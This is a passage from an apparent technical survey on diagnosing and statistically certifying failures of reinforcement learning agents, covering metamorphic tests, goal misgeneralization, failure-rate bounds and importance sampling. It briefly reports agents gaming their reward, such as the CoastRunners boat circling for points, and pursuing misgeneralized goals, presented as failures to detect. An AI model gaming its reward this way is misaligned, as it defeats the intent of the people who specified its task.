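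Their paper, Zhang, Song and colleagues' *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software* (2025), gets around this by running the training software on artificial tasks with a known good answer. A one-dimensional example shows the idea. Suppose a quantity x changes at each step according to

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t),

where u is the agent's action. Left alone, x grows by 20% per step. The controller u = −0.7x halves it at every step instead. Control theory then supplies a kind of energy, here V(x) = 4x²/3, which this controller reduces at every step until x reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues generate many such systems at random, usually with several dimensions, and reward the agent for keeping V and x small. A good controller exists for each system by construction, so correct software should find one that makes V fall.

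The test starts each trained agent from many random states, lets it take one step, and counts how often V has fallen. In one version, an agent passes only if V fell from every state, and the software passes if at least 75% of its agents do. On a collection of programs, half with known faults, the test's verdicts were correct 75.2% of the time, averaged over different pass marks. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time. The version just described was 53.6% more accurate than a panel of human experts who judged the trained agents, which implies that the experts were right at most 65% of the time.

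The method assumes that fault-free software will nearly always learn to reduce V, which Zhang and colleagues call a conjecture. It also replaces the real simulator with simple artificial ones, so it cannot detect faults in the real one. But this substitution can help locate a fault. If the training software does well on tasks with known answers and badly on the real task, the simulator and the connection to it are worth checking. One way to check the connection is to compare records step by step, as Gou and Lu did.

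### Failures that no policy could have avoided

A car may meet traffic that makes a crash inevitable, and a walking robot may be so far off balance that no movement can prevent a fall. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) looked at how often failure is unavoidable in LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on its legs on uneven ground. Their agent was well trained, with an average reward of 175 out of a possible 200.

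To find difficult situations, the researchers ran the simulation for up to 25 steps, sometimes with random actions and sometimes with actions drawn from the policy. They kept the resulting states that differed enough from those already collected, and let the agent take over from each. They then used a search procedure to examine the states from which the agent crashed. At least half of the crashes were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a bug would have given at least twice the true number of bugs.

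That proportion applies to states produced partly by random flying, and would probably be different for ordinary landings. It also depends on how long before the crash the examination begins. A crash may be unavoidable one second before impact because of a poor decision made five seconds earlier. To judge the whole episode, an engineer has to find the last state from which some policy could still have succeeded and check what the agent did there.

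### Could a better policy have succeeded?

Eniser and colleagues define a bug precisely. Let F(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails when it starts from state s, and let F*(s) be the lowest such probability that any policy can achieve. Then s is a bug in π if

F(π, s) > F*(s).

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, call the task of finding avoidable failures the bug confirmation problem. It is hard because whether a failure was avoidable depends on what the best possible policy would have done, and that policy is usually unknown. If engineers knew it, they would use it instead of the agent. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* notes that deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as finding an optimal plan.

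Finding one policy that succeeds where the agent failed is often an easier way to show that the failure was avoidable. In a simulation without chance events, an engineer can restart from the same state and try a human player, a slow search program or an agent from another training run. The KataGo losses were avoidable, since human players can see how to save the ring. If every policy tried fails, the question stays open, because an untried one might succeed.

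A substitute policy may succeed only because of chance, such as a more favourable wind. Eniser and colleagues therefore also use a weaker test that fixes the simulator's random seed, so that both policies face the same chance events. This test can still fault a sensible decision that happens to turn out badly under that particular seed. Such cases were rare in LunarLander, where 98% of the failures that the test identified were also bugs by the full definition.

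### Failing an easier version of a task

Eniser and colleagues found a way to confirm some bugs without a better policy to compare the agent against. If an agent copes with a difficult situation but fails in an easier one, the failure must have been avoidable.

This is an application of metamorphic testing, a method for checking software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers, which should return the same result for (a, b) as for (b, a). If the results differ, the tester can tell that the program is wrong without knowing the correct sum.

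For a policy, the tester needs a pair of states of which one is certainly no harder than the other. In Eniser and colleagues' Highway game, a car has to reach the end of a two-lane road without hitting other traffic. Removing a car ahead of the agent makes the task easier, because any driving that avoided a crash before will still avoid one. So the lowest achievable failure probability cannot be higher in the easier state. If the agent fails more often there, then

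F(π, easier) > F(π, harder) ≥ F*(harder) ≥ F*(easier),

and the easier state is a bug. The first step is what the tester observed. The second holds because no policy can do better than the best one, and the third because removing the car did not make the task harder.

The tester starts from a state in which the agent sometimes fails, adds a car at a safe distance, and runs both versions 50 times each. If the agent crashes in 20 runs of the original and 5 runs of the version with more traffic, that is good evidence of a bug. A difference of 6 against 5 could easily be luck, and Eniser and colleagues left proper statistical limits to future work. They tried up to 500 harder versions of each state.

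Highway was simple enough for the researchers to work out the true answers as well. Their test found an average of 553 of the 589 bugs that a perfect test would have found in the same states. The other two games were too complex for this check. They made these games easier by lowering the ground in LunarLander, which gives the craft more time, and by smoothing the path of a walking robot.

The test can confirm a bug but not rule one out. If an agent fails in both versions, the situation may be impossible, or the agent may be bad at both. The changes also have to be small, because an agent rarely does worse on a much easier task. The reasoning is wrong if the supposedly easier state is harder in some way the tester overlooked. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* reduces this risk for classical planning problems, which have a complete formal description, by deriving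 suitable pairs of states automatically.

### Which behaviour did the reward favour?

Once engineers know that a failure was avoidable, they can check whether the reward caused it by comparing the agent's score with the score the intended behaviour would have earned. The CoastRunners boat scored more by circling than it could have by finishing the race, so the reward favoured the failure. In CoinRun, an agent that ran past the coin scored 0 when collecting it would have scored 10, so that failure must have another cause.

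The comparison should cover average returns as well as the failed episode. The corner-cutting Turtlebot policy had a slightly higher average return than the policy that never crashed, so the reward favoured the occasional crash. But when the corner-cutting policy crashed, it scored less than it would have for arriving safely, so an engineer looking at that episode alone would wrongly conclude that the reward was fine.

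### Does the behaviour follow the goal when the goal moves?

An agent that has learned the wrong goal and one that has lost its competence both earn low rewards, but a tester can tell them apart by moving objects in the environment and watching where the agent goes. The CoinRun agent still reached the end of the level when the coin was placed elsewhere, which suggests that it had kept its competence but learned the wrong goal.

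The test has to distinguish between all the plausible goals. Moving the coin away from the end of the level shows whether the agent is trying to get the coin or get to the end, but an agent that still goes to the end could be heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to distinguish these two, and the results suggested it was moving right. In a maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape.

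They also give a formal criterion for distinguishing pursuit of a wrong goal from aimless behaviour. It compares two explanations of an observed run τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible policies d

One test compares two probabilities of an agent's run τ. The first is the probability of the run if the agent were pursuing some reward R, which has prior probability η(R). The second is its probability if the agent were following an arbitrary rule d that need not serve any goal. If the agent earns little reward in the new situation and the first probability is higher on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Researchers have calculated both probabilities in a small grid world. This may be impractical in larger tasks, since one way to obtain p(τ | R) involves training agents on every candidate reward.

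Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a more general test of intention. By their definition, an agent intends an action to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once it, too, was guaranteed to cause that outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

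The same question applies to the CoinRun agent. If the game gave the agent the coin wherever it went, an agent that ran right to get the coin would no longer have a reason to do so. But a trained policy is fixed and may not respond to a guarantee it never met in training, so the agent could keep running right out of something like habit. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test agrees with their definition based on the agent's beliefs and preferences only if the agent keeps choosing the best action when its environment changes. Many trained agents don't, and for them moving the coin is the more informative experiment.

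### How close the agent came to bringing the outcome about

Investigators of an accident may want to know whether an agent acted as if it were aiming at the harmful outcome. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) offers a numerical measure of the evidence for this. The measure requires a model of the environment as a Markov decision process, from which software can calculate exact probabilities.

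Take a state s and an outcome such as hitting a pedestrian. Let H(s) be the highest probability of that outcome that any policy can achieve from s, L(s) the lowest, and P(s) the probability under the agent's actual policy. The scope of agency is the gap between the extremes, which measures how much power the agent had over the outcome:

σ(s) = H(s) − L(s)

The intention quotient is the actual policy's position within that gap:

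ρ(s) = (P(s) − L(s)) / (H(s) − L(s))

A quotient of 1 means that the agent did as much as any policy could to bring the outcome about, and 0 means that it did as much as any policy could to prevent it. The investigator chooses two thresholds. A quotient above the upper one counts as evidence that the agent was aiming at the outcome, and a quotient below the lower one counts as evidence that it was not. The investigator draws no conclusion if the scope of agency is too small, as when H = 0.95 and L = 0.93, because a crash was then nearly certain whatever the agent did.

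Now suppose H = 0.9, L = 0.1 and P = 0.5. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent had a lot of power over the outcome. The quotient is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.5. With thresholds of, say, 0.25 and 0.75, this falls in the undecided range. That is the right result, because the same value could come from a car with poor sensors that was aiming at the pedestrian, a car that took no account of pedestrians, or a careful car that misjudged where this pedestrian was.

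The same numbers do settle a different question. If the outcome is the failure under investigation, L(s) is Eniser and colleagues' F*(s). A policy with a failure probability of 0.5 where 0.1 was achievable has a bug, whatever it was aiming at. (Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow investigators to leave out unreasonable policies, such as a car that stops when nobody is near. The bug is then relative to the policies that remain.)

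For a whole run, they average the quotients and give each state a weight equal to its scope of agency:

ρ(run) = Σ σ(s)·ρ(s) / Σ σ(s)

If a second state in the example has a quotient of 1 but a scope of only 0.1, the result is (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.9, or about 0.56. A plain average would be 0.75, because it would give the second state half the weight even though the agent could hardly change anything there.

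When the result is undecided, the method examines similar scenarios, such as ones in which the car was going more slowly or the pedestrian was visible earlier. It adds scenarios until the average quotient crosses a threshold or the number of scenarios reaches a limit. If the quotient stays high across many of them, poor sensors or bad luck become less convincing explanations. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents the measures as a way to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm.

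An outcome can have a quotient of 1 without being the agent's goal. If Bob's fire is certain to destroy Alice's car, his quotient for that outcome is 1, because no one could have done more to destroy it. Ward and colleagues' definition correctly treats the car's destruction as a side effect. The quotient is better for ruling goals out, since an agent that could have brought about an outcome but consistently kept its probability low was probably not aiming at it.

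### From an observed failure to its probable kind

The tests work best in an order that puts the cheap checks and the ones that could invalidate the others first.

1. Recalculate the failed episode's rewards from its recorded states and actions, compare them with what the training program received, and check that the simulator behaved plausibly. A discrepancy points to a programming fault. If the records agree but doubts remain, run the training software on a task with a known answer.
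2. Restart from states earlier and earlier in the episode and look for any policy that succeeds, or use the easier-version test. If nothing succeeds even from the starting state, the failure was probably unavoidable. Otherwise, examine the agent's decisions from the last state in which success was possible.
3. Compare the agent's average return with that of a policy that behaves as intended. If the agent's is higher, the reward is probably wrong.
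4. If the intended behaviour would have earned more, list the other goals that would explain what the agent did, and build situations that separate them. An agent that skilfully and repeatedly reaches one of these has probably learned the wrong goal.
5. If no goal fits, or the agent is plainly still pursuing the right one, the likely cause is lost competence. An estimate of success that stays high until just before the failure, like KataGo's, is further evidence for this.

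## Measuring how often an agent fails

Knowing why an agent failed once is not enough to predict how often it will fail again. If a robot crashed once in 50 test drives, its owner has to decide whether to use it without knowing whether it will go on to crash once in 20 drives or once in 500. The standard method is to run many episodes, count the failures and calculate how high the failure probability could plausibly be. This works even when the agent's inner workings are unknown.

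For the Turtlebot, the tester first fixes the distribution of starting situations, for example by drawing the start and the target at random from the room's free floor. The tester then defines failure so that every drive clearly passes or fails, here as touching anything or not reaching the target within 500 steps. Next, the tester chooses the highest acceptable failure probability, say 1%, a confidence level, say 95%, and the number of drives. After making these choices, the tester runs the drives, each from a newly drawn start, and uses the number of failures to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. The tester accepts the robot if the bound is no higher than 1%. Making the choices in advance stops the tester from adjusting them, even unconsciously, to suit the results.

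The count includes failures that no policy could have avoided, so it measures the risk of using the agent under these conditions, not how many bugs the agent has.

### When no episode fails

If each episode fails with probability p, the chance that N independent episodes all succeed is (1 − p)^N. A tester who wants 95% confidence needs enough episodes that an agent at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

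(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

N ≈ 3/p.

For a limit of 1 in 100, the exact number of failure-free episodes needed is 299. For 1 in 10,000, it is 29,956. If each episode is a one-minute drive, the first test takes about five hours and the second about 500.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People often misread it as a 95% probability that this particular robot meets the limit. For example, if a workshop made only bad robots, about one in 20 might pass, and every robot that passed would be bad.

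Anyone who trains many policies and keeps one that passes may be keeping one that passed by luck. Suppose 100 policies each fail in exactly 1% of episodes, and the tester runs each for 299 episodes. The chance that at least one finishes without a failure is over 99%. The tester can guard against this by running a fresh set of episodes on the chosen policy, or by requiring a higher confidence level for each test.

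### When some episodes fail

One failure in 299 drives is an observed rate of only 0.33%, but it is no longer enough evidence for a 1% limit. The usual way to calculate the bound is the Clopper–Pearson method. For k failures in N episodes, it finds the value of p at which so few failures would be just improbable enough to rule out:

Σ C(N, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)^(N − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

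C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j episodes fail, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With k = 0, the sum has one term and the formula reduces to the zero-failure rule. With one failure in 299 drives, the bound is about 1.6%. The robot could still have passed if the tester had planned a longer test, since the bound falls to 1% with one failure in 473 drives or two in 628.

The method is exact for any number of episodes. A common shortcut approximates the distribution of the number of failures with a bell curve, which works badly when failures are rare. If there are no failures, the simplest version of the shortcut gives an upper bound of zero on the failure rate, even after only ten episodes.

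### From one episode to many uses

An owner usually cares about a whole period of use. If every use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A robot that fails on average once in 10,000 drives has a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first 10,000. The same calculation can be used to choose a limit on the failure rate. An owner who will accept a 1% chance of any failure in 10,000 drives needs a failure rate of about one in a million, and showing that takes about three million test drives without a failure. Evaluators of agents built on language models also use measures based on repeated runs.

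The formula assumes that each use draws a new start from the distribution. If the start alone determines whether a drive fails, a robot that always sets out from the same charging station will fail on every drive or on none.

### Testing a policy that the buyer cannot open

Phone companies buy equipment from several vendors, and some of it may soon contain learned policies that tilt antennas or control transmission power. The vendors may keep the policies' neural networks and training rewards secret. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for buyers who can only send a policy observations and receive its actions.

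The experiments used policies trained for the study on three simulated tasks. A four-legged walker has to move forward within a speed limit, while a point-shaped robot and a car each have to reach goals without entering hazards. The training algorithms were PPO, TRPO and a "Lagrangian" version of each, which adds a penalty for safety costs and adjusts its size during training. The simulator reports safety costs separately from the reward. An episode counts as a failure if the agent misses its task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget of 100.

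Each policy ran for 10,000 episodes in every test setting, and passed if the upper bound on its failure probability was at most 5%. The settings usually included nine combinations of noise levels in the observations and actions. If nine bounds are each calculated at 90% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong is more than 10%. GS and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, dividing the permitted 10% chance of error by nine, so that each bound has only a 1.1% chance of being too low.

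Of the 12 policies, two passed without any added noise. The table shows six of the 12.

| Policy and task | Missed task | Broke budget | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, walker | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
| PPO, car | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Fail |
| PPO-Lagrangian, point robot | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Fail |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, car | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
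| TRPO-Lagrangian, point robot | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, walker | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |

A buyer who checks only the task or only safety can accept a bad agent. The TRPO walker passed on its task but broke its safety budget almost every time, and the PPO-Lagrangian point robot passed on safety but missed its goal too often. Checking only safety is even more misleading when observations are noisy. When GS and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the observations, the TRPO walker failed at its task in 94% of 10,000 episodes but never broke its safety budget, because a robot that has fallen over doesn't exceed the speed limit.

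Checking each criterion separately can also miss an unacceptable failure rate. The TRPO-Lagrangian car would have passed a 5% limit on missed tasks and a 5% limit on exceeded budgets, but the two kinds of failure mostly occurred in different episodes, so their combined rate was higher than the buyer would accept.

The size of the budget, which the buyer has to choose, also has a large effect. The Lagrangian policies were trained with a cost limit of 25, a quarter of what the test allowed. For the TRPO-Lagrangian point robot under small disturbances, the average upper bound was 3.3% with a budget of 100, 20% with a budget of 50 and 48% with a budget of 25.

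### Why an observed 4.6% failed a 5% limit

The TRPO-Lagrangian car failed in 460 of its 10,000 episodes, or 4.6%, but an agent with a true failure probability slightly above 5% could also have failed that rarely by luck. After the correction for nine settings, the upper bound on the car's failure probability was 5.1%. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9%, and the car would have passed.

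Although the car was rejected, its failure probability is probably a little below 5%, and about 16,000 episodes with the same share of failures would have been enough to certify it. The same car passed when random errors of up to moderate size disturbed its actions, with an observed failure rate of 4.4%, 0.2 percentage points lower than without the errors. Chance alone could easily produce that difference between two sets of 10,000 episodes, so there is no reason to think that the errors helped.

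An agent whose failure rate is far below the limit needs much less testing. At 90% confidence and without the correction, GS and colleagues calculate that 45 episodes are enough to pass a 5% limit if none fail. One failure raises the number to 77, five raise it to 184, and 100 raise it to 2,275. To save effort, they suggest starting with few episodes and adding more only while a pass still looks feasible.

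Extending a test after a failure breaks the guarantee unless the tester corrects for it. An agent that fails in exactly 5% of episodes has a 9.9% chance of completing 45 episodes without a failure. If the tester responds to a single failure by continuing to 77 episodes, the agent's total probability of passing rises to about 14.5%. Further extensions raise it again. A tester who wants to check the results during the test has to plan the checks in advance and use a stricter bound at each one.

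### A reward bound of little use

GS and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on each policy's average return. For the PPO point robot with slight noise in its actions, the average over 10,000 episodes was about 26, but the lower bound was about −274, which is so far below the average that it is almost useless to a buyer.

The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any quantity that always stays between two known values a and b:

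true average ≥ observed average − (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.1/9, the square root is 0.015. The gap between the average and the bound is 300, so the assumed range b − a must be 300 / 0.015 = 20,000. GS and colleagues do not state this range, but the same gap appears in all three tasks. The TRPO-Lagrangian walker averages about 2,860, so the bound is still useful after subtracting 300. For the point robot, the assumed range is hundreds of times larger than the average return.

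The gap shrinks only with the square root of N, so reducing it from 300 to 1 by running more episodes would take 900 million episodes. A narrower range helps much more. If the task's rules guaranteed returns between −50 and 50, the gap would be 1.5. The range must be guaranteed, not taken from the lowest and highest returns seen so far, because a rare, enormous loss that never occurred in testing could still lower the true average. Failure counts avoid this problem because each outcome can only be 0 or 1.

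Even a tight bound of this kind would apply only to the average return, so the agent could still earn less than the bound in some episodes.

### The conditions a certificate covers

A buyer can map an agent's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it may be used, by repeating the test under different conditions. Without noise, the TRPO-Lagrangian point robot failed in 2.9% of episodes. With the largest random errors GS and colleagues added to its actions, it failed in 3.0% and still passed. With the smaller of their two levels of random noise in the observations, it failed in 39%. Its domain therefore includes motors with random errors of this size but excludes sensors with this much random noise.

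A certificate has to specify the distribution of the noise as well as its size, so "5% action noise" would be ambiguous. The TRPO-Lagrangian walker passed with 3.4% failures when its action errors came from a uniform distribution of size 0.05. It failed in 13% of episodes when the errors had the same nominal size but came from a Gaussian distribution, which has no fixed maximum.

The guarantee also holds only at the combinations that the buyer tested. GS and colleagues draw their domains as continuous regions, which requires assuming that nothing unexpected happens between the tested points. That is probably reasonable for small changes in friction, but less so if the policy's behaviour changes abruptly when a sensor reading crosses some value.

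### Are the episodes independent?

The formulas treat each episode as an independent draw. GS and colleagues meet this condition by resetting the simulator and drawing a new start and new noise for every episode. The condition is easy to violate by accident. If both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, 299 drives from the same start will be identical and count as only one draw.

On a real robot, a low battery or a dirty sensor can affect many drives in a row. Suppose drives come in groups of ten that succeed or fail together. Then 300 clean drives provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure probability is 9.5% instead of 1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model such dependence with a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous one did. A tester can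 then include beliefs about dependence in the calculation instead of assuming independence.

### Does the test resemble the use?

When GS and colleagues changed the layout of the car's surroundings, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's failure rate rose from 4.6% to 19% after changes they had labelled "mild" and to 16% after "hard" ones. The PPO policy's failure rate rose from 20% to 91% and 68%, respectively. Both policies failed more often after the "mild" changes, so the researchers had not correctly predicted which layouts would be harder.

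A tester who knows roughly how use will differ from testing can adjust the bound. If no starting situation is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most c times the failure probability in the test. For example, if narrow corridors make up 5% of test drives but 25% of real ones, and no other kind of start is more than five times as common in use as in the test, a bound of 1% becomes 5%. No such factor exists for situations that the test left out, so the test provides no bound for them.

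### Is it still the same policy?

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that such systems are safe, requires a reliability claim to be based on tests of the same version of the software that the claim covers. An engineer who retrains the agent to fix a failure therefore has to start testing again from the beginning. If a buyer accesses the policy over the internet, the vendor could also replace it after the test without the buyer noticing.

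GS and colleagues trained only one policy, from one random seed, for each algorithm and task. Their 10,000 episodes measure that policy's failure rate precisely, but don't show whether another TRPO-Lagrangian run would pass.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

The zero-failure rule becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. Engineers who certify aircraft software met this problem long before deep reinforcement learning, because a common requirement was a failure probability of about one in a billion per flight.

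In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long black-box testing would take for a system required to have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours between failures on average, so testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one failure.

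They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In the first of six programs they studied, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 after six repairs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to find 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The extrapolation is even harder to justify for a learned policy, which engineers usually repair by retraining.

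The other is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. If three versions failed independently, each once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when researchers tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder for everyone. Letting three policies trained from different seeds vote would have the same problem, since all three learned from the same reward in the same simulator.

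Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. With one reasonable way of representing that ignorance, the probability that it will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

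After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours without failing to give it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

Simulation has weakened the practical side of this argument. Computers can run millions of episodes overnight for a simple robot, and a method called importance sampling can concentrate on likely failures and correct the estimate afterwards. In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing makes much longer tests feasible, but point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works and recognises every failure. For a robot, the main doubt is whether the simulator resembles the world closely enough. Three million simulated drives without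 a failure support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate in the simulator, but they cannot reveal a problem that makes the robot fail once in 1,000 real drives if the simulator omits its cause.

They also reject the fixed limits that others have attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much a tester can establish depends on the system, what else people know about it, and the money available.

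### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian statistics offers a way to use that other knowledge. It treats the unknown failure probability X as uncertain, starts with a prior distribution that expresses what the assessor believes before the test, and updates it with the results. After k failures in N episodes, the probability that X is within the limit p is

Pr(X ≤ p | data) = ∫₀ᵖ xᵏ(1 − x)^(N−k) dF(x) / ∫₀¹ xᵏ(1 − x)^(N−k) dF(x),

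where F is the prior distribution. This is the statement that people often want from a 95% confidence level and do not get.

The weakness is that few assessors can justify a complete distribution F, and when the test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of F that they may have chosen for convenience. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for a target failure probability ε and the prior confidence θ that the agent meets it, instead of a complete distribution. They also use a lowest possible failure rate, which makes no difference when no episode fails. They then consider every prior distribution that fits these beliefs and use the one that gives the least favourable answer.

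For a clean test, the least favourable distribution is easy to describe. It places the whole of θ at ε, the worst value that still meets the target, and the rest just above p, where a bad agent is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The confidence after N clean episodes is then

θ(1 − ε)^N / [θ(1 − ε)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^N].

Suppose the limit p is 1 in 10,000 and the designers aimed for ε = 1 in 100,000. If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that they succeeded, it takes about 8,300 episodes without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent meets the limit, compared with 30,000 under the ordinary rule. With 94% prior confidence it takes about 2,100, and with 95% it takes none. With only 50% it takes about 32,700, which is more than under the ordinary rule.

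So the method can greatly reduce testing, but only for an assessor who is already nearly convinced. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise concludes that the method could make testing autonomous vehicles feasible if initial confidence is relatively high. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning in 1993 to make the opposite point. In their example, an observer who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it will probably run for a million must have given it almost even odds of doing so before the test.

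Both are right about the mathematics, and the disagreement is over whether anyone can justify the prior confidence. A good record with earlier agents might justify it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90% after eight successes. But each success here means an agent with a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, and showing that for a single agent takes about 300,000 failure-free episodes by the zero-failure rule. The eight agents would also have to be similar to the new one, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between learned policies.

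Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source of confidence, the separate safety system that many autonomous vehicles carry for a simple job such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers can build such a system without machine learning and check it by conventional methods, so they may have good reasons to trust it before the first test drive. Even then, Zhao and colleagues expect some reliability targets to remain too high to verify in practice.

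## Searching for failures that ordinary tests miss

Most episodes in ordinary testing cover situations that the agent handles easily, so finding a rare failure can take many episodes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid for about 300,000 episodes to stand without falling, starting each episode from a random standing pose. The trained agent still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 episodes would have had a 91% chance of seeing no fall. By the zero-failure rule, the tester would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, more than the training took.

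A good search runs the agent mainly in situations where it is likely to fail, so the tester needs a way to guess beforehand which situations those are.

### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

One way is to train a second network, called a failure predictor, to estimate the probability that the agent will fail from a given start. It learns from starts that led to failure and starts that did not. But with an agent this reliable, even another 300,000 episodes would provide only about three examples of failure.

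Uesato and colleagues took their examples from earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. The training program could record every start and outcome with little extra work. They trained the predictor on the last 200,000 training episodes, leaving out the period when the agent fell very frequently. They also gave the predictor two inputs to help it account for differences between versions: how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training program was adding to the actions.

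This assumes that the weak and strong versions have trouble with the same situations. In the ideal case, the failure probability from start x for version θ is a product,

F(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g is the difficulty of the start and h is the weakness of the version. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the same number of episodes gives 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn g. The predictor may be badly wrong about h for the final version, but this does no harm, because the search only needs to know which starts are harder than others. Real agents do not follow the formula exactly. If the final version has a way of failing that earlier versions never showed, the predictor has no examples of it.

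To search for a fall, the researchers drew 10,000 poses from the ordinary distribution and ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this with new poses until the agent fell. Drawing new poses each time kept the tests varied in case the predictor was wrong about some poses.

They tested five humanoid agents and five agents that drove a car in a racing simulator, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. For the median humanoid agent, the search took an average of 33 episodes to find a fall, against 110,000 for random testing. For the median driving agent, it took 5 episodes to find a crash, against 1,000. The median reductions in episodes were 3,100-fold for the humanoids and 198-fold for the drivers. The reductions in time were smaller because training the predictor also takes time. Finding a fall took 76 minutes instead of 77 hours, and finding a crash was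 27 times faster.

Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starts from which the agent had failed during training, most recent first. For the median humanoid, this took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing needed, and it didn't require training a predictor. But one humanoid had learned to handle all of those starts, so rerunning them found no failures, even though the humanoid could still fall from others.

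### From chosen tests to a failure rate

An agent that fell after 33 carefully chosen episodes does not fall once in 33 ordinary ones. Importance sampling is a way to correct for the choice. Let p(x) be the probability of start x in ordinary use, q(x) the probability with which the tester samples it, and F(x) the agent's failure probability from there. The tester records 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and multiplies each result by the weight

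w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

On average, the weighted result is

Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · F(x) = Σ p(x) · F(x),

summed over all starts. The right-hand side is the failure probability in ordinary use. Because q cancels, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be correct on average if the tester repeated the whole test many times. The only condition is that q(x) must be above zero for every start that occurs in use and can lead to failure. A start that the tester can never select drops out of the sum.

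Suppose that 1% of starts are hard, that the agent fails in 1% of episodes from those starts, and that it never fails from any others. Its failure probability is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. An ordinary test of 10,000 episodes will contain one failure on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. Now suppose the tester draws half of the episodes from the hard starts. A hard start has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and any other start has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. About 5,000 episodes begin from hard starts and about 50 of them fail, so the estimate is

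50 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.0001,

which is correct. The estimate is also much steadier, with a standard error of about 14% of the true value. Ordinary testing would need about 500,000 episodes to do as well.

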